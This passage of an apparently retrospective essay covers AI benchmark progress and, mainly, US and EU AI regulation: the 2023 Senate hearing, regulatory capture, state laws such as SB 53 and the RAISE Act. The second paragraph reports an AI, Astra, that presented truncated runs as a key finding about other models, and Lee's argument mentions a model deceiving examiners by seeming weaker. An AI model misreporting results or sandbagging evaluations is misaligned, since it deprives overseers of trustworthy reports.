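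There were no passes partly because Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its own work. The Remote Labor Index tests a wider range of jobs, from architecture to video, and measures the share of freelance projects on which an AI does at least as well as a paid professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score has risen to 15.8 percent, from 2.5 percent when the index came out. A 2023 claim that chatbots couldn't do a professional's work would therefore now be wrong for about one project in six. Some of the gain may come from better software around the models.

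The 2021 warning about readers has held up best, because they still can't tell from a fluent report whether the work behind it is sound. For one of Epoch's tasks, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and capped their output so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do.

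## Regulation and the companies' part in it

Halpern's "Congress Really Wants to Regulate A.I., but No One Seems to Know How" appeared on May 20, 2023, four days after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee to regulate his industry. Dick Durbin of Illinois said he couldn't recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Altman may have been acting in the public's interest, OpenAI's or both. The policies that OpenAI and its rivals have lobbied for since then are better evidence of his motives than his testimony.

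### Three plans for Congress

*Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the official transcript of the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing, records three witnesses with different plans. Altman wanted a new federal agency to license the most capable models. A model would have to pass safety tests before release, including one for whether it could copy itself onto other computers. Outside experts would audit the results, and the agency could revoke a license. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest way to decide which models needed a license was by the amount of computation that went into them, but he preferred to go by what a model could do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. Startups, researchers and open-source developers working below that threshold would face lighter rules.

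Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, wanted Congress to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Under her proposal, companies would have to test high-risk uses for bias, report the results, and tell people when they were dealing with a machine. When Lindsey Graham asked her whether AI needed its own agency, she said "I don't think so", arguing that existing regulators could already act in their fields. But she agreed with another senator that those regulators lacked money and powers, and later told Cory Booker that she could imagine the need for a specialized agency.

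Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of language models, asked for a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration gives new drugs. A company would have to pass it before releasing a system to, say, 100 million people, and an agency would then monitor the product and could recall it. He also wanted an international body, access for independent scientists and public money for safety research. He complained that nobody outside OpenAI knew what GPT-4 was trained on.

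Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, distrusted the idea of an agency because, in his experience, agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". He proposed letting people harmed by AI sue. Marcus objected that a lawsuit can take a decade, and Hawley asked whether that was slower than Congress. On copyright, at least, Hawley has been right so far. The authors who sued Anthropic won final approval of their settlement in under two years, while Congress has left the question of AI training to the courts.

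### How asking for rules can help a company

The economist George Stigler, who gave the theory of regulatory capture its best-known form, wrote that as a rule "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes this line and warns against concluding that all regulation is futile. The article describes AI as especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, the companies know far more than officials, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

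A license can protect established companies just by being expensive. If the testing, paperwork and lawyers cost $5 million a year, a company with $1 billion in revenue would spend half a percent of it on the license, while a startup with $5 million in revenue would have to spend all of it, so it would probably stay out of the market. Marcus warned the senators about this, calling it regulatory capture. Altman had just made much the same point, opposing any burden that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't".

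Altman's threshold would have spared most startups, but not the ones OpenAI had most reason to fear, those about to catch up. Those companies would already be spending heavily, though. Altman had said in April 2023 that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, and a $5 million license would add less than 5 percent to that. Delays and officials' freedom to refuse a license would probably matter more than the fees. The system would have been hardest on developers who let anyone download their models, since they couldn't recall the copies if they lost the license.

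Talk of future rules can also draw attention away from products already on sale. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, so GPT-4 would presumably not have needed a license. He was much vaguer about current disputes. When Marsha Blackburn asked him to promise not to train on musicians' copyrighted work without their consent, he said that creators should benefit and that OpenAI was still talking to them, but he didn't promise. When asked who should be liable for the harm AI does, he said he didn't know yet.

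The senators spent most of the hearing on current problems in areas such as elections, jobs, music and local news, and Altman said that focus was appropriate. He also supported labels on AI-generated images and independent audits of a model's accuracy.

Altman may also have had a good reason to want a license. A company that spends six months testing a model, as he said OpenAI had done with GPT-4, may lose customers to a rival that spends one. A rule that bound both companies would remove that disadvantage. Licensing might be sound policy even if his motives were bad, and Marcus, who had just accused OpenAI of drifting from its mission, wanted something very similar. Marcus, who was sitting next to Altman, also told the senators that Altman's sincerity was obvious up close. That is some evidence about Altman, but it doesn't help much in judging a law that other people would write and OpenAI's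 lawyers would help shape.

Montgomery's plan also suited her employer, IBM, which sells AI systems to other businesses. Rules on how AI is used put much of the burden on whoever deploys a system.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that regulatory capture need not be corrupt, because officials who rely on an industry for expertise can easily come to share its views. The paper adds that teachers, doctors, lawyers and others whose work AI threatens could also press a central regulator to protect them. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, was more worried that a regulator would be too weak. He said companies would "run circles around" any agency without its own scientists.

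His worry is closer to what specialists expect. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts, who mainly feared that industry influence would lead to no rules, weak rules or rules that favored some goals too heavily over others. Fifteen named agenda-setting, or influence over which problems get attention, as a way companies could bring this about, and thirteen named advocacy. The interviews recorded informed opinions and did not measure what companies achieved.

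In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 methods of regulatory capture and found 249 instances in 100 news articles, often alongside the claim that regulation stifles innovation. They don't claim to have measured how much capture occurs. Their definition is broad enough to include contentious readings of copyright law, so OpenAI's fair use defense might count as capture even though a court may yet accept it.

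### The case for waiting

Two days after the hearing, the journalist Timothy B. Lee published *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* in his newsletter, Understanding AI. His main complaint was that nobody had worked out how Altman's proposed licensing would operate. Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, told him she was "a little perplexed" by the proposal.

Lee thought the tests would be hard to design. Officials would have to decide which answers were bad enough to keep a chatbot off the market, and Republicans and Democrats would disagree about what counts as disinformation. A law that required a license to generate political speech would probably violate the First Amendment. A model capable of deceiving people, the kind Altman most feared, might deceive its examiners by seeming weaker and more harmless than it was. And a model that was safe by itself could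 become dangerous inside a program that let it make plans and carry them out. Lee noted that such programs didn't yet work very well, but METR's measurements of long software tasks show that they do now, which makes this last objection more serious.

Lee also questioned the lesson that nearly every senator drew from social media, that Congress had acted too late. He doubted that legislators could have foreseen the damage 10 or 20 years earlier, and pointed out that people still disagreed about how to repair it. A licensing law passed in 2023 might have entrenched OpenAI and Google while missing the problems that mattered. He suggested waiting a year or two while paying for research. He also wanted an agency to look for weaknesses in the computer security of power plants, pipelines and similar infrastructure, which would help whether the attacker was a person or a machine.

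Lee's argument against Altman's plan is strong because the plan had so little detail, but it is weaker against narrower measures. Congress could have required companies to say what they had trained a model on, or to report serious accidents, without predicting the future of AI, and that information would have made later laws easier to write.

### The criticism of her headline

Another critic, Tveten (2023), thought the press was making excuses for Congress. Her article for the media watchdog FAIR, *In AI Regulation Coverage, Media Let Lawmakers off the Hook*, opened with two headlines, one from Wired and the other from Halpern's article. Common Dreams also ran the piece, as *Mainstream Media Gives Congress an Unearned Redemption Arc on AI* (2023). Tveten objected that the press portrayed lawmakers as wanting to act but baffled by the technology. She thought this obscured a simpler explanation,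 that many of them had reasons not to act.

She cited a New York Times report that 97 members of Congress had owned stock in companies their committees could affect. Don Beyer, vice chair of the House AI Caucus, had traded shares in Microsoft and Google's parent company while sitting on a House subcommittee that investigates technology. Tveten also asked why the European Union could draft an AI law when its leaders were no more expert than America's.

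This hardly counts as criticism of Halpern, because Tveten never names her and quotes nothing from her article but the headline, which an editor may well have written. By 2024, Halpern was accusing the companies of regulatory capture herself, in "The Coming Tech Autocracy".

Tveten's criticism is partly right about the wider coverage. Owning shares gives a legislator a motive, but she doesn't show that owners acted differently from other legislators, and the three she names sat in the House, not on the Senate subcommittee. Her European comparison is better, though the European Commission had proposed its law in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT. Some of the bafflement was also real. Bloomberg Government's *AI Threats Confront Eager Congress Grappling With Learning Curve* (2023) quotes Hawley on guardrails: "But what does that mean? I don't know." Yet he had just heard three witnesses answer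 that question and had offered his own answer. Congress had proposals, though sketchy ones, and didn't choose between them.

The headline's other claim, that Congress really wanted to regulate, looks more doubtful now. In May 2024, after almost a year of closed-door meetings with more than 170 people, a bipartisan group of senators published a 20-page plan. They asked for at least $32 billion a year in AI spending but, as Fortune (2024) reported, proposed no specific regulation.

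### What legislators did

Congress has passed narrow measures, such as a 2025 law against publishing intimate deepfakes without consent, but no comprehensive AI law. Schonander and MacCarthy (2026) were still urging Congress to pass one in June 2026.

States went further. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed it and said the federal government should handle such risks. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that eight of the state's Democrats in Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom asking for a veto, saying they supported AI regulation but that this bill went too far. Newsom vetoed it. Blumenthal had described this pattern at the 2023 hearing, saying that industries often tell Congress they favor rules, "but not those rules".

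Three states have since passed milder laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the trade site The Paypers, it covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, the law firm Morrison Foerster reports. The audits begin in 2028.

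Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, while OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a company as complying with state rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

None of these laws requires a license, and by 2025 Altman no longer seemed to want one. At a Senate hearing that May, Ted Cruz asked him how harmful a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior approval would be, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". He could reasonably distinguish a light license from a heavy one, but in 2023 he had said licensing was for the more powerful systems to come, and those systems were closer by 2025.

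The industry's larger effort was to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 its allies in Congress tried to ban such regulation for ten years. The House passed the ban as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, which suggests that the industry does not control Congress. That December, the consumer group Public Citizen (2025) told a House committee that Congress was again under pressure to override state laws, and to grant AI developers broad immunity. The same month, President Trump signed an order that mainly directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though Birhane and colleagues describe it as a ban. New York's governor still signed the RAISE Act, a state AI law, days later.

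OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also backed a political fund that pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies friendly to the industry. The fund's first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress.

So far, the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed have been closer to the truth than people who feared that OpenAI would use licensing to shut out startups. New York's law exempts small companies and puts its costs on the largest, and much of the industry's lobbying has been for weaker rules or none.

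In Europe the companies got more of what they wanted. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied the EU in 2022 to keep general-purpose models like GPT-3 from automatically counting as high-risk. That position was defensible and close to Montgomery's, but much less demanding than the one Altman took before the Senate. In July 2025 a group of European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act's main duties.

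The companies got a shorter delay than they had asked for. An amendment to the EU's AI Act, in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027, according to The National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products, it moved them from August 2027 to August 2028. Birhane and colleagues accuse the European Commission of uncritically adopting the industry's call to "simplify" the Act before it was fully in force. The Commission also had a practical reason for the delay, since the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready.
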